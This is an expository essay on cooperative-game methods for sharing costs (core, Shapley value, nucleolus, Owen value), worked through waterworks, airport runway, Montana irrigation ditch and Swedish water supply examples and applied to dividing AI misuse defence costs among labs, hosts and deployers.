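# Shapley values and other cooperative-game methods for sharing AI defence costs among many contributors

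## How cooperative game theory divides a shared cost

Cooperative game theory is a branch of mathematics that studies how the members of a group might divide a shared gain or cost. It starts from what each possible group of people or organisations could earn, or would have to spend, by itself. Economists and engineers have applied it to the costs of reservoirs, airports and telephone networks. The same methods could in principle divide the cost of defending society against misused AI.

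The defence cost is what society spends to prevent or limit harm from misused AI, such as by finding and patching software flaws. Four kinds of company help make this spending necessary. A frontier lab trains the most capable models and usually keeps their weights (the numbers that make a model work) private. An open releaser publishes its weights for anyone to download. A host stores, distributes or runs models that others made. A deployer builds a model into a product or service. Suppose a hospital pays to patch its systems because AI has made break-ins cheaper. Its bills don't show how much each company owes. The attackers may have used a model that one company trained, another hosted and a third put into a coding tool. If any one of the three had not taken part, the hospital might well have needed most of the same patches.

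Cost-sharing problems are much older than AI. Young (1985), in *Cost Allocation*, says they typically have two features: the shares must add up to exactly the cost, and there is no objective basis for attributing the cost directly to particular products or services. People therefore have to argue about fairness, and the mathematics helps mainly by showing them what they commit themselves to when they call a division fair.

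### Three towns and one waterworks

Young, Okada and Hashimoto (1982), in *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development*, use an invented example small enough to check by hand. Three neighbouring towns need water. Town A has 100,000 inhabitants, B has 40,000 and C has 10,000. Separate waterworks would cost A $6.5 million, B $4.2 million and C $1.5 million, a total of $12.2 million. One joint waterworks would cost $10.6 million. Everyone agrees that the towns should build together and save $1.6 million, but they still have to decide how to split the $10.6 million.

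Splitting the cost of a joint plant by population, the obvious method, would charge Town A about 7.07 million, more than the 6.5 million it would pay for its own plant. Splitting it by water use would charge A even more, 7.42 million. Both methods ignore what the towns could do without each other, which is the information game theorists consider most important.

In their vocabulary each town is a player, meaning a party among whom a cost is divided. A coalition is any subset of the players, including one player alone or all of them. The cost function lists, for every coalition S, the cost that would arise if only its members took part, and the usual notation for that cost is c(S). Three players form seven coalitions:

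| Coalition | c(S), million dollars |
|---|---|
| A | 6.5 |
| B | 4.2 |
| C | 1.5 |
| A and B | 10.3 |
| A and C | 8.0 |
| B and C | 5.3 |
| A, B and C | 10.6 |

Towns A and C gain nothing by pairing up (8.0 is just 6.5 plus 1.5), because B lies between them. This will matter later.

The table gives two costs for each player. The stand-alone cost is what a player or group would spend if it took part without the others. B's is 4.2 million. The leave-one-out cost is how much the total would fall if only that player were absent. Without B, the other two towns would spend 8.0 million instead of 10.6 million, so B's leave-one-out cost is 2.6 million. A's is 5.3 million and C's is 0.3 million.

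Charging each town only its leave-one-out cost, the amount it adds to the bill by joining the other two, would not cover the full bill. The three charges of 5.3, 2.6 and 0.3 million total 8.2 million. Young, Okada and Hashimoto (1981) note in *Sharing Costs Fairly*, a plain-language account of the same research, that the towns would still have to find another 2.4 million, more than a fifth of the bill. The shortfall arises because each leave-one-out cost treats one town as the last to arrive, after the others have paid for the large pipes, and the three towns cannot all be last. Charging stand-alone costs would collect 1.6 million too much, because they treat every town as the first to arrive.

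The gap can be far larger than this. If two open releasers each publish a model good enough to force the same set of software patches, removing either one saves nothing. Both have a leave-one-out cost of zero, even though the patches must still be paid for in full.

Water planners in the United States customarily charge each participant its leave-one-out cost first, then divide the remaining cost in proportion to what each would still save compared with going alone. Under this method, the three towns would pay 6.02, 3.56 and 1.02 million. These charges look reasonable, but the only justification for the second step is that it covers the remaining cost, and Young and colleagues call the method's use of marginal costs ad hoc.

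### Divisions that no group has reason to reject

One approach is to first rule out any division in which a group pays more than its stand-alone cost. The remaining divisions form the core. For the towns, A can pay at most 6.5 million, A and B together can pay at most 10.3 million, and the table gives the limits for the other groups.

The core can also be described by the minimum each group must pay. If A and B together pay at most 10.3 million of a 10.6 million bill, then C must pay at least 0.3 million, which is C's leave-one-out cost. In the same way, any limit on what one group pays sets a minimum for everyone else. So a division lies in the core exactly when each group covers at least the cost that its presence adds, and no group subsidises another. In the example, the core contains every split of the 10.6 million in which A pays between 5.3 and 6.5 million, B between 2.6 and 4.2 million,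 and C between 0.3 and 1.5 million.

Serrano's *Cooperative Games* (2007) traces the idea of the core to the economist Francis Edgeworth in 1881 and its game-theoretic form to Donald Gillies in 1959. In a 1942 study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US government corporation that built dams, Joseph Ransmeier proposed that no purpose or combination of purposes should be charged more than a dam built for it alone would cost. Young observes that this is the core, though Ransmeier did not call it that.

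The core has two weaknesses as a rule for dividing a bill. It usually contains many divisions, as it does here, where C might pay 0.3 million or 1.5 million. It can also contain none. Young gives an example with three identical players, in which serving one alone costs 6, any two together 7, and all three 11. Cooperation saves money, since the cheapest alternative, a pair and a single, costs 13. But if every pair pays at most 7, the three together pay at most 10.5, which doesn't cover the bill of 11. Any split that covers it therefore charges some pair more than the 7 it would pay without the third player.

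### The Shapley value

Leave-one-out costs add up to less than the total because each town is charged as if it joined last. Shapley (1953), in *A value for n-person games*, found a rule that amounts to varying the order in which the players join. If the towns sign up one at a time, each can pay whatever it adds to the cost. In the order B, C, A, B pays 4.2 million, C raises the cost from 4.2 to 5.3 and pays 1.1, and A raises it from 5.3 to 10.6 and pays 5.3. Another order gives different payments. The Shapley value is each player's added cost on joining, averaged over every possible joining order.

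| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6.5 | 3.8 | 0.3 |
| A, C, B | 6.5 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| B, A, C | 6.1 | 4.2 | 0.3 |
| B, C, A | 5.3 | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| C, A, B | 6.5 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| C, B, A | 5.3 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Sum | 36.2 | 21.2 | 6.2 |
| Sum divided by 6 | 6.033 | 3.533 | 1.033 |

Each row adds up to 10.6, so the averages do too, apart from rounding. The orders are hypothetical and serve to weigh all the situations in which a player's arrival might have raised the cost. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) describes the result as an unbiased measure of a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random.

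With many players it is quicker to group the orders by who has already arrived. Write n for the number of players and s for the number in coalition S. Player i's share is then the sum, over every coalition S that contains i, of

(s − 1)! × (n − s)! ÷ n! × (c(S) − c(S without i))

The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. The other members of S come before i and everybody else comes after in (s − 1)! × (n − s)! of the n! possible orders, so the fraction is the chance that i completes S. Town A has a one-third chance of coming first, a one-sixth chance of coming second after B, a one-sixth chance of coming second after C, and a one-third chance of coming last. Multiplying these chances by 6.5, 6.1, 6.5 and 5.3 respectively and adding the results gives 6.033 again.

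All three shares fall inside the core, as Shapley shares always do when a player's added cost never rises as the coalition it joins grows. In other cases they can fall outside it. In the real Swedish project that the same researchers studied, the Shapley value charged one group of municipalities slightly more than its stand-alone cost.

Shapley justified averaging over all orders with equal weight by showing that only this rule meets a few modest requirements. The shares must add up to the whole cost. Two players who add the same amount to every coalition must pay the same. A player who adds nothing to any coalition must pay nothing. If two cost functions on the same players are added together, each player's share of the combined cost must equal the sum of its shares of the separate costs. Shapley's original paper counts three axioms because it combines the first and third of these requirements,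 while later texts usually list four.

The last requirement, additivity, differs from the other three. A town can see why it should pay the same as an identical town, or nothing if it adds no cost. Additivity compares the answers to different problems, and it is not clear who has been wronged when it fails. Serrano ranks it lowest of the four in ethical content and treats it as a mathematical convenience. Young offers a somewhat better defence, based on accounting. Suppose an authority splits a defence bill into patching and monitoring, and divides each separately. Under an additive rule, each company pays the same total as if the authority had divided the bill whole, so nobody can gain by lobbying over budget categories. That is a real advantage for an administrator, but it still seems a weak reason to call every other rule unfair.

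The Shapley value can be derived without assuming additivity. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity*, replaced both additivity and the rule about players who add nothing with a single condition. If a player adds at least as much cost to every coalition under one cost function as under another, its share under the first must be at least as high. Only the Shapley value satisfies this condition together with full division and equal treatment, and additivity then follows. In practice, if a company reduces the defence cost it adds to every group of other companies, its share cannot rise, even if the costs that other companies add have changed.

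Basteck and Huettner (2023) also derive the Shapley value, replacing additivity with immunity to certain manipulations. No coalition may profit by shifting worth among its own subgroups or by having a lower worth. Since the Shapley value has three different justifications, the weakness of additivity is not much of an objection to it.

Equal treatment should be questioned more than it is, at least for harms. It depends only on the cost function, so two players with the same effect on costs must pay the same, whatever their size, profits or fault. A host that ignored warnings would owe as much as one that took every precaution if their presence added equal costs. This hardly matters for three towns that need water. Anyone who thinks it matters for AI companies has to give up equal treatment and use a weighted Shapley value, which gives players unequal weights, for example by degree of fault,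 and then has to justify those weights.

### The nucleolus

*The nucleolus of a characteristic function game* (Schmeidler, 1969) introduced another way to divide a shared cost, called the nucleolus. Under any proposed division, a coalition's saving is its stand-alone cost minus what its members pay in total. Among all coalitions smaller than the full group, the one with the smallest saving is treated worst. The nucleolus is the division that makes this smallest saving as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on.

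Finding it is a problem in linear programming, the standard technique for getting the best value of some quantity under a set of straight-line constraints. Write a, b and c for the three towns' payments and e for the saving that every coalition is sure to get. The task is to make e as large as possible while

- a ≤ 6.5 − e, b ≤ 4.2 − e and c ≤ 1.5 − e
- a + b ≤ 10.3 − e, a + c ≤ 8.0 − e and b + c ≤ 5.3 − e
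- a + b + c = 10.6

Adding the constraints on the single towns gives 10.6 ≤ 12.2 − 3e, so e cannot exceed 1.6 ÷ 3, or about 0.533. At that level each town must pay exactly that much less than its stand-alone cost, which makes the payments 5.967, 3.667 and 0.967 million. Every pair saves more than 0.533, so the constraints on the pairs also hold. Only this division reaches the maximum, so we don't need to consider the next-worst coalition.

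When the core is empty, the same program still has a solution, but e is negative. In Young's example with three identical players, each pays a third of 11, so each pair pays about 0.33 more than its stand-alone cost. No other division makes the largest overcharge smaller.

For the towns, the nucleolus splits the 1.6 million dollar saving equally, though it does not always do so. B pays about 133,000 dollars less under the Shapley value. Because of the towns' locations, A and C cannot save anything without B, so adding B tends to make the others cheaper to serve, and the Shapley value credits B for this when it averages over the orders in which towns can join. The nucleolus depends only on the tightest constraints, which in this example are those on single towns.

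Another good argument for the nucleolus is that no subgroup that accepts the rule has a reason to renegotiate. Suppose the towns settle C's payment at 0.967 million, and A and B then reopen their part of the deal, counting what each could still arrange with C at that price. If they apply the nucleolus again, they arrive at 5.967 and 3.667 million, the same figures as before. Young reports a theorem by A. I. Sobolev that the nucleolus is the only rule with this consistency property whose answers also stay the same, in substance, when someone changes the currency or moves a town's purely local costs in or out of the shared account.

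The weakness of the nucleolus is that it depends on how one measures a coalition's saving. Young and colleagues used total dollars and also tried two other measures. If one counts savings per member, the payments become 6.1, 3.4 and 1.1 million. If one counts them in proportion to what a coalition could save by itself, B receives the entire 1.6 million saving and pays only 2.6 million, while A and C pay their full stand-alone costs. B's bill can therefore differ by more than a million dollars depending on how one defines bad treatment, a much larger spread than the gap between the nucleolus and the Shapley value. The Shapley value requires no such choice unless someone adds weights.

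### Partners who can leave and companies that the law charges

The towns are partners, and if A dislikes its share, it can build its own waterworks. *Game Theory and Cost Allocation Problems* (Tijs and Driessen, 1986) describes the whole field as concerned with people who decide to work together to save costs. In that setting, the core matters mainly because a division outside it gives somebody a reason to leave.

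A levy on AI companies would be a different thing. A frontier lab does not join a coalition to enjoy cheaper patching of hospital computers, and it has no separate defence system that it could build for its own share of the harm. A coalition here is only a hypothetical world in which some companies released models and others did not, and c(S) is what society would have had to spend in that world. The threat to walk away, which disciplines the towns, has no counterpart. (A company might leave the country to avoid the levy, but the hospital's bill would not get smaller.)

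Young and colleagues say the core still has some use when cooperation is mandatory. Its upper limit on what a group pays rests on strategy, but the matching lower limit, that every group covers at least the cost it adds, is a principle of fairness that applies even then. A legislature could adopt it as a ban on cross-subsidy. Serrano treats the core mostly as a prediction of what free bargaining would produce, and the Shapley value mostly as a standard of what players deserve. On that reading, the Shapley value is the more natural starting point for a charge that the law imposes, and an empty core is less worrying than it would be among volunteers.

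A further and perhaps more important difference is that harms can cost more together than apart. Serving two groups of towns together never costs more than serving them apart, because they can always build separately. But suppose one company's model finds software flaws and another's tool turns known flaws into working attacks. Either alone would cost society nothing, but both together make 10 million dollars of defence necessary. The core caps each company's charge at its stand-alone cost, which is zero, so any division that raises money breaks the cap. The core also requires each company to pay at least its leave-one-out cost, which is the full 10 million, so the two minimum charges add up to twice the bill. The Shapley value and the nucleolus both charge each company 5 million. Volunteers would never have joined on those terms, but the defence still has to be paid for, and the hospital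 pays if neither company does.

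## Airport runways and landing fees

A runway is probably the simplest shared cost that game theorists have studied. Large aircraft need longer runways than small ones, and a runway long enough for the largest aircraft can serve all the others at no extra cost. The airport therefore builds one runway of that length and must decide how much each user should pay towards it.

Suppose four aircraft, A, B, C and D, need runways that would cost 8, 11, 13 and 18 million dollars if the airport built for each one alone. All four can use D's runway, so the total cost is 18 million. This is an airport game, a cost-sharing problem in which a group's cost equals that of its most demanding member. A runway for A and C costs 13 million, and a runway for any group that includes D costs 18 million.

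Equal shares don't work here because A, B and C would subsidise extra length that only D needs. Each aircraft would pay 4.5 million, so those three would pay 13.5 million in total, but a runway for them would cost only 13 million.

The sequential rule avoids this by splitting the runway into stretches and dividing the cost of each stretch equally among the aircraft that need it. All four aircraft need the first stretch, which costs 8 million dollars, so they all share that cost. A doesn't need the next stretch, which costs 3 million, so only B, C and D pay for it. The cost of each later stretch is divided in the same way.

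| Stretch | Cost, million dollars | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough for A | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Extension for B | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Extension for C | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Extension for D | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 18 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 |

For any number n of aircraft, number them from the least to the most demanding and write c₁, c₂ and so on for their stand-alone costs. Aircraft i then pays

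c₁ ÷ n + (c₂ − c₁) ÷ (n − 1) + … + (cᵢ − cᵢ₋₁) ÷ (n − i + 1)

The rule originated outside game theory. Fiestras-Janeiro and Mosquera (2009), in *Sharing costs in airport and highway problems*, trace it to Baker and Associates in 1965 and Thompson in 1971, who both proposed dividing the cost of each stretch of runway among the take-offs and landings that require it. Thomson (2014), in *Cost allocation and airport problems*, remarks that people who meet the problem for the first time often come up with this rule themselves.

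### Why the sequential rule gives the Shapley value

Littlechild and Owen (1973), in *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case*, found that the existing rule for landing charges produces exactly the Shapley value of the airport game. This makes it unnecessary to list the 24 orders in which four aircraft can join. The Shapley value is what each aircraft would pay on average if they arrived in random order and the airport lengthened its runway as needed, charging each newcomer for whatever it had to add. The first of B, C and D to arrive would pay for the whole 3-million extension. Each of the three is equally likely to come first, so each pays a third of it on average. The cost of every other stretch is likewise split equally among the aircraft that need it.

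Shapley's axioms lead to the same answer. Each stretch of runway can be treated as a separate cost-sharing problem. The aircraft that need the stretch have identical effects on its cost, so they pay equally, and the others add nothing to the cost and pay nothing. Additivity then requires each aircraft's fee for the whole runway to equal the sum of its fees for the stretches, which is hard to object to. Dubey (1982), in *The Shapley Value as Aircraft Landing Fees–Revisited*, stated a set of natural properties directly for runways and proved that only the Shapley value has them all.

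The division always lies in the core, because no group pays more than a runway of its own would cost. A group pays nothing towards stretches that none of its members need, and at most the full cost of the stretches they do need, which is what its own runway would cost.

Márkus, Pintér and Radványi (2026), in *The Shapley value for airport and irrigation games*, derive the same result from concavity, which means that the cost a member adds never rises as the coalition it joins grows. For example, B adds 3 million dollars to the cost of the runway if it joins A, but nothing if it joins A and C.

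Checking whether some other division lies in the core is also easy. Thomson shows that, as long as nobody's payment is negative, it is enough to check the groups that start with the least demanding aircraft and add the next ones in order. Here A may pay at most 8 million, A and B together at most 11 million, and A, B and C together at most 13 million. In the core, D therefore pays at least 5 million, the cost of the last extension, and may pay as much as the entire 18 million, with the others paying nothing.

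### What the nucleolus charges instead

The nucleolus usually requires a series of linear programs, but for runways Thomson gives a recursive formula. It finds the payments one at a time, starting with the least demanding aircraft:

- A pays the smallest of 8 ÷ 2, 11 ÷ 3 and 13 ÷ 4, which is 3.25 million.
- B pays the smaller of (11 − 3.25) ÷ 2 and (13 − 3.25) ÷ 3, which is also 3.25 million.
- C pays (13 − 3.25 − 3.25) ÷ 2, which is 3.25 million again.
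- D pays the remaining 8.25 million.

The nucleolus makes the smallest saving of any coalition as large as possible, which is why it divides 13 million by four even though only A, B and C share it. A, B and C together save whatever is left of the 13 million after their payments. B, C and D would need the full 18-million runway even without A, so they save only A's payment. Similarly, the group without B saves B's payment, and the group without C saves C's. These three payments and the saving of A, B and C as a group add up to 13 million, so the smallest of the four amounts is largest when all four are equal.

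Under the Shapley value A pays 2 million, so B, C and D together save only 2 million. By the standard of the nucleolus they are the worst-treated group, so A has to pay more. This seems a weak reason to charge A more, because B, C and D need a long runway whether or not A ever lands, and A already pays an equal share of the only stretch it uses.

Under the nucleolus, A's fee also depends on factors unrelated to A. If C needed only B's 11-million runway, A's fee would fall from 3.25 to 2.75 million, although A would use the same stretch as before, while its Shapley fee would stay at 2 million.

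A more practical problem appears when airports charge by the landing. Suppose each of the four aircraft lands 100 times and every landing counts as a player. The Shapley totals stay at 2 million for A's landings, 3 million for B's, 4 million for C's and 9 million for D's. But under the nucleolus, A, B and C now pay about 4.32 million each in total, and D pays only about 5.04 million. The formula divides 13 million by 301 instead of 4, so the smaller aircraft pay almost all of it for their 300 landings. D's operator would pay 3.2 million less than if the airport had counted aircraft.

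Thomson's survey contains several other rules, and three of them have an obvious appeal. One makes payments as equal as the core allows, another makes them proportional to stand-alone costs unless the core forbids it, and another gives every aircraft the same saving unless that would require a negative payment. Applied to the four aircraft, they give the following divisions, in million dollars:

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
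|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Nucleolus | 3.25 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 8.25 |
| Payments as equal as possible | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.33 | 5 |
| Proportional to stand-alone cost | 2.88 | 3.96 | 4.68 | 6.48 |
| Equal savings | 0 | 3 | 5 | 10 |

All five divisions are in the core, but D's bill varies by a factor of two among them. Parties who agree on the costs can still disagree about what to equalize.

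### Birmingham Airport, 1968–69

Littlechild and Thompson (1977), in *Aircraft Landing Fees*, applied the model to Birmingham Airport in England. They pointed out that most airports had very little congestion, although economists writing about airport pricing had mostly discussed it. They proposed that aircraft types should share the common cost of the runway like members of a club, and derived rules of thumb for landing fees from the Shapley value and the nucleolus. To their knowledge, their study was the largest numerical application of game theory up to then.

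The data are available in a software package, *Analysis of Cost Allocation for Airport Problems* (Bernárdez Ferradás, Sánchez Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025). They cover 11 aircraft types and more than 13,000 take-offs and landings. That is about a year of commercial traffic, since *Birmingham Airport*, in Hansard, the record of the British Parliament, gives 14,572 commercial movements for 1968 and 13,721 for 1969. For each aircraft type, the data set lists the number of movements, the average fee the airport charged, the maintenance cost per movement and an assumed capital cost. The package therefore lets readers compare the actual fees with those that the different rules would produce.

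The package's example uses a sharing rule to divide only the capital cost of construction, then adds each aircraft type's maintenance cost per movement. This makes sense, since a cost that can be traced to a particular landing doesn't need a sharing rule. The capital costs are assumptions, because an airport knows what it spent on the runway it built but has to estimate what a shorter one would have cost.

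Littlechild and Thompson also considered how long the runway should be, and their data include estimates of the benefit of each movement and the cost of diverting it. The basic airport game leaves out this question because it takes everybody's needs as given. In the example with four aircraft, the last extension costs 5 million and serves only D. If D's operator and passengers gain less than 5 million from it, the airport should build only the runway that costs 13 million and let D land elsewhere, even if the full 18 million could be divided fairly.

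Ordinary landing charges use a cruder method. Oxera's *Pricing signals at airports* (2018) describes the basic charge for runway use as a fee per tonne of maximum take-off weight. Heavier aircraft often need more runway, so the fee partly reflects need, but an aircraft that weighs twice as much as another pays twice as much even if both need the same runway. Oxera calls this approach relatively simple but notes that it does not necessarily reflect the marginal effect on an airport's costs.

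### How Montana ranchers share their ditches

Irrigation ditches have the same structure as runways. The rancher nearest the headgate, where water enters from the river, needs only the first stretch of ditch, while the last rancher needs all of it. Many ranchers agreed how to share repairs decades before Shapley published his value, so their methods are some evidence of what people choose without advice from economists.

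*Environmental Determinants of Cost Sharing* (Aadland and Kolpin, 2001) used two mail surveys of irrigators in Carbon and Stillwater Counties, Montana, to find out how ranchers divided costs on 94 shared ditches. On 67 of them, everyone paid for every repair at the same rate, wherever the damage was. On the other 27, the rules protected ranchers from costs further down the ditch, usually by splitting the cost of each repair among the ranchers at or below it. This sequential rule gives the Shapley value.

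One respondent described such a ditch, where four owners hold five shares because the last owner has more land and holds two. The cost of a repair near the river is split among all five shares. Beyond the first owner's headgate it is split among the other four, beyond the second among the remaining three, and so on. The respondent liked that the last owner could spend money on the long final stretch without needing everyone's agreement. This is the sequential rule with shares as the players, so the last owner pays a double portion for every stretch.

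But the group of 27 also includes ditches where each rancher maintains only the part on his own land. That is a different rule, because the first rancher gets no help with a stretch that everybody uses. In a later paper using the same surveys, *Equity Basis Selection in Allocation Environments*, Aadland and Kolpin (2011) excluded 14 of the original 98 ditches because they either had a single user or followed this rule. Four had a single user, so about ten followed the rule. That leaves roughly 17 ditches where the ranchers had adopted something like the Shapley value, fewer than one in five of the ditches with several users.

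Thomson's remark that people find the sequential rule by themselves therefore looks somewhat optimistic. Most ranchers preferred a rule that can charge those near the river more than a ditch of their own would cost. They also didn't seem to regard it as temporary. Users of only one ditch reported a recent change, and some practices were more than a century old. The ranchers' ancestors had good reason to avoid arguments. The later paper cites a Montana ditch whose owners, in the early 1890s, spent four times as much on legal expenses as on maintenance and operation.

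The choice of rule also followed a pattern. Aadland and Kolpin fitted a statistical model to the features of each ditch and estimated how these changed the chance of finding equal rates for all repairs:

- An additional user raised the chance by 0.9 percentage points, perhaps because equal rates are easier to calculate.
- Moving the first rancher from about one mile to two miles from the river raised it by 20.6 points. Everybody uses that first stretch, so the longer it is, the less the two rules differ.
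- Adding a mile to the far end of the ditch lowered it by about 4 points. Upstream ranchers then have more to lose from paying for the whole ditch.

Self-interest seems to matter as well as fairness. Equal rates were more likely where more of the irrigated land lay towards the end of the ditch, and Aadland and Kolpin suggest that ranchers there voted for the rule that lowered their bills. The model classified 87 of the 94 ditches correctly, compared with 67 for always guessing equal rates. However, the test favours the model, because it had ten explanatory variables and the researchers fitted it to the same ditches.

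On 18 ditches, neighbours gave conflicting accounts of the rule they used, and the researchers generally accepted the majority's account. They suggest that ranchers near the river may never hear about repairs at the far end, and so may think everyone shares all costs when only the downstream users pay for those repairs.

### Charging airlines instead of aircraft

As the case of the rancher with two shares shows, the airport game leaves open who counts as a player. Montana ranchers divided costs by user, by acre or by share of water. Aadland and Kolpin note that an airport could divide its costs across airlines, flights, passengers or revenues. The sequential rule works with any of these, but the bills differ depending on which is used.

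The Owen value takes both aircraft and airlines into account. It is a Shapley value computed first between groups of players and then inside each group. The airlines join in random order, and all of one airline's aircraft join, also in random order, before any of the next airline's. Vazquez-Brage, van den Nouweland and Garcia-Jurado (1997) applied it to runways in *Owen's coalitional value and aircraft landing fees*. Airlines with aircraft that need a given stretch of runway split its cost equally, and each airline divides its share equally among those aircraft.

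Vazquez-Brage and colleagues found that airlines gain by merging under this method. If each of the four aircraft belongs to a different airline, the bills are 2, 3, 4 and 9 million as before. If A's and B's airlines merge, three airlines instead of four share the first stretch, at 2.67 million each, and the same three share the 3-million extension for B, at 1 million each. The merged airline pays 3.67 million, while its two parts used to pay 5 million. C's bill rises from 4 to 4.67 million and D's from 9 to 9.67 million. The total cost of the runway stays the same, and the merger shifts 1.33 million of it from the merged airline to the other two.

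The same thing happens on any runway. Suppose k airlines need a certain stretch and two of them merge. Their combined share of its cost falls from 2 ÷ k to 1 ÷ (k − 1) if k is greater than two, and they pay all of it either way if k is two. If only one of the merging airlines needs the stretch, that airline's share doesn't change. A merger therefore never raises the two airlines' combined bill, and it lowers the bill whenever a third airline needs a stretch that both of them use.

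When aircraft or landings are the players under the ordinary Shapley value, a merger between airlines doesn't change the fees, because they depend on the aircraft and not on its owner. This seems a good reason to charge by the landing. The Owen value is also awkward because an airline with a thousand landings a year pays no more for a stretch of runway than an airline with one, provided both have an aircraft that needs it.

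The usual defence is that large customers do get better terms. Gómez-Rodríguez, Davila-Pena and Casas-Méndez (2024), in *Cost allocation problems on highways with grouped users*, apply the Owen value to tolls on the AP-9 highway in Spain, and note that truckers and frequent travellers often use their bargaining power to get lower fares. That is a reason to expect such discounts in a negotiated price, but it is much less clear that a public authority should include them in a charge it sets by law.

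Under code-sharing, several airlines sell seats on the same flight, so a single landing can belong to more than one group. In *A contemporary approach on revisited cost allocation using airport games*, Saavedra-Nieves and Fiestras-Janeiro propose another extension of the Shapley value, which allows groups to overlap.

### Why runways are an easy case

A general problem with n players requires a cost for every coalition, or 2ⁿ − 1 figures. With 20 players, that is 1,048,575. An airport game with 20 players requires only 20 figures, the cost of each player's runway, because the other coalition costs follow from them. If every landing at Birmingham were a player, the number of coalitions would have more than 2,000 digits, but the sequential rule requires only a cost and a number of movements for each of the 11 aircraft types.

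The runway method works because each player has a single measurable need, and because meeting a large need also meets every smaller one. Engineers can determine how much runway an aircraft requires, and an airline that understated it would be asking for a runway too short for its own aircraft to land on safely. A party has much more room to argue when its need is a matter of opinion. A runway model of AI defence would require capability levels to meet the same two conditions.

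The method also works when the needs don't lie along a single line. Márkus and colleagues study branching ditches. In one example, the first rancher has a branch that costs 12, the second and third share a section that costs 5, and the third needs a further section that costs 8. Splitting each section equally among its users gives shares of 12, 2.5 and 10.5. These shares are still the Shapley value and still lie in the core. Fiestras-Janeiro and Mosquera describe a similar result for highways, where trips can start and end at different junctions. In all these cases, the total cost consists of separate items, and each item costs the same whether one or all of its users are present.

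Heavy traffic can break that condition, since a stretch of runway may cost more when more aircraft use it. Thomson lists crowding among the open extensions of the model. He also notes that the basic model holds demand fixed, whereas a high fee may lead an airline to use smaller aircraft or fly less. The condition fails more completely when players create a cost only in combination, as the flaw-finding model and the attack tool do in the earlier example. Neither costs anything alone, so a runway model would put their joint cost at zero, whatever the real cost.

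## Water supply in southern Sweden

To divide most shared costs, someone has to estimate what every coalition would have spent. An airport runway is an exception, because its cost can be divided without those figures. Young and colleagues, who invented the three-town example, also estimated these figures for a real region, Skåne in southern Sweden.

Eighteen municipalities in southern Sweden took their water from local wells and from two lakes, Vombsjön and Ringsjön, each with its own pipeline system. In the 1940s some of them realised that these sources might not meet future demand. Several formed a joint company, Sydvatten, which in the late 1960s began to design an 80-kilometre tunnel from Lake Bolmen, outside the region. Whether the tunnel was worth building depended on how many municipalities joined, which depended on what they would have to pay. The company divided costs in proportion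 to population. Construction costs then rose steeply, while demand grew more slowly and local water proved more plentiful than expected, which cast doubt on this rule.

The tunnel would not deliver water before the late 1980s, so the researchers studied the period from 1970 to 1980. They designed a system of ordinary pipelines and wells to supply the extra water that, according to 1970 forecasts, each municipality would need by 1980. Their cost figures are for this system, not the tunnel.

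### Estimating the cost of every coalition

Eighteen municipalities can form 262,143 coalitions, far too many to estimate the cost of each. The researchers therefore merged the municipalities into six groups, which can form only 63 coalitions. They based the groups on past associations, geography, existing pipes and the natural routes for new ones. Group H, for example, consists of the municipalities already on the Ringsjön pipeline, plus Svalöv, which lay in the middle of the main route.

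| Group | Municipalities | Population | Stand-alone cost | Leave-one-out cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ängelholm, Höganäs, Klippan, Åstorp, Bjuv | 85,000 | 21.95 | 17.36 |
| H | Helsingborg, Landskrona, Svalöv, Eslöv | 176,300 | 17.08 | 9.85 |
| K | Kävlinge, Lomma | 26,800 | 10.91 | 0.82 |
| L | Lund | 69,000 | 15.88 | 6.40 |
| M | Malmö, Burlöv, Staffanstorp | 287,300 | 20.81 | 12.89 |
| T | Trelleborg, Vellinge, Svedala | 59,500 | 21.98 | 14.06 |

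Costs here and below are in million kronor. Grouping the 18 municipalities was sensible, but it may have affected the result. As with merged airlines, dividing a bill among groups and then within each group can give different shares from treating every municipality as a separate player.

For each coalition, the researchers looked for the cheapest combination of lakes, wells and pipes. They could treat each stretch of pipe separately. A wide pipe costs more to lay than a narrow one but less to pump water through, so for any flow there is a cheapest diameter. Doubling the flow calls for a pipe only about 35 per cent wider. Larger treatment plants are also cheaper per litre. By the formula for Lake Vombsjön, doubling a plant's capacity raises its construction cost by about 67 per cent. The researchers had no cost data for the separate stages of treatment at the lakes, so they estimated these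 costs from the data they had.

The researchers also had to decide which costs to include in the calculation. A town needs pipes under its own streets whoever supplies the water, so that cost can go directly on the town's bill. But some towns first had to pump the incoming water up to a reservoir, and the cost of pumping depended on the pressure at which the water arrived, which could depend on which towns had built the system together. The researchers assumed that the pressure was always the same, which let them leave local distribution out. Other engineers might reasonably have included different costs and arrived at different totals for the same coalitions.

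By these estimates, the six groups would spend 108.61 million kronor separately and 83.82 million together, a saving of 24.79 million. H, K and L could save about two-thirds of that, 16.61 million, without the other groups. H owned the Ringsjön system, which had more spare capacity than M's system at Vombsjön. Lund was close to both lakes but owned neither system, and going alone would have cost it more than three times as much per unit of water as it would have cost M.

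### Seven ways to divide the bill

| Group | By population | By extra water demand | Separable costs | Shapley value | Nucleolus | Nucleolus, savings per member | Nucleolus, proportional savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.13 | 13.07 | 19.54 | 20.01 | 20.35 | 20.03 | 20.36 |
| H | 21.00 | 16.01 | 13.28 | 10.71 | 12.06 | 12.52 | 12.46 |
| K | 3.19 | 7.30 | 5.62 | 6.61 | 5.00 | 3.94 | 3.52 |
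| L | 8.22 | 6.87 | 10.90 | 10.37 | 8.61 | 9.07 | 8.67 |
| M | 34.22 | 28.48 | 16.66 | 16.94 | 18.32 | 18.54 | 18.82 |
| T | 7.07 | 12.08 | 17.82 | 19.18 | 19.49 | 19.71 | 19.99 |

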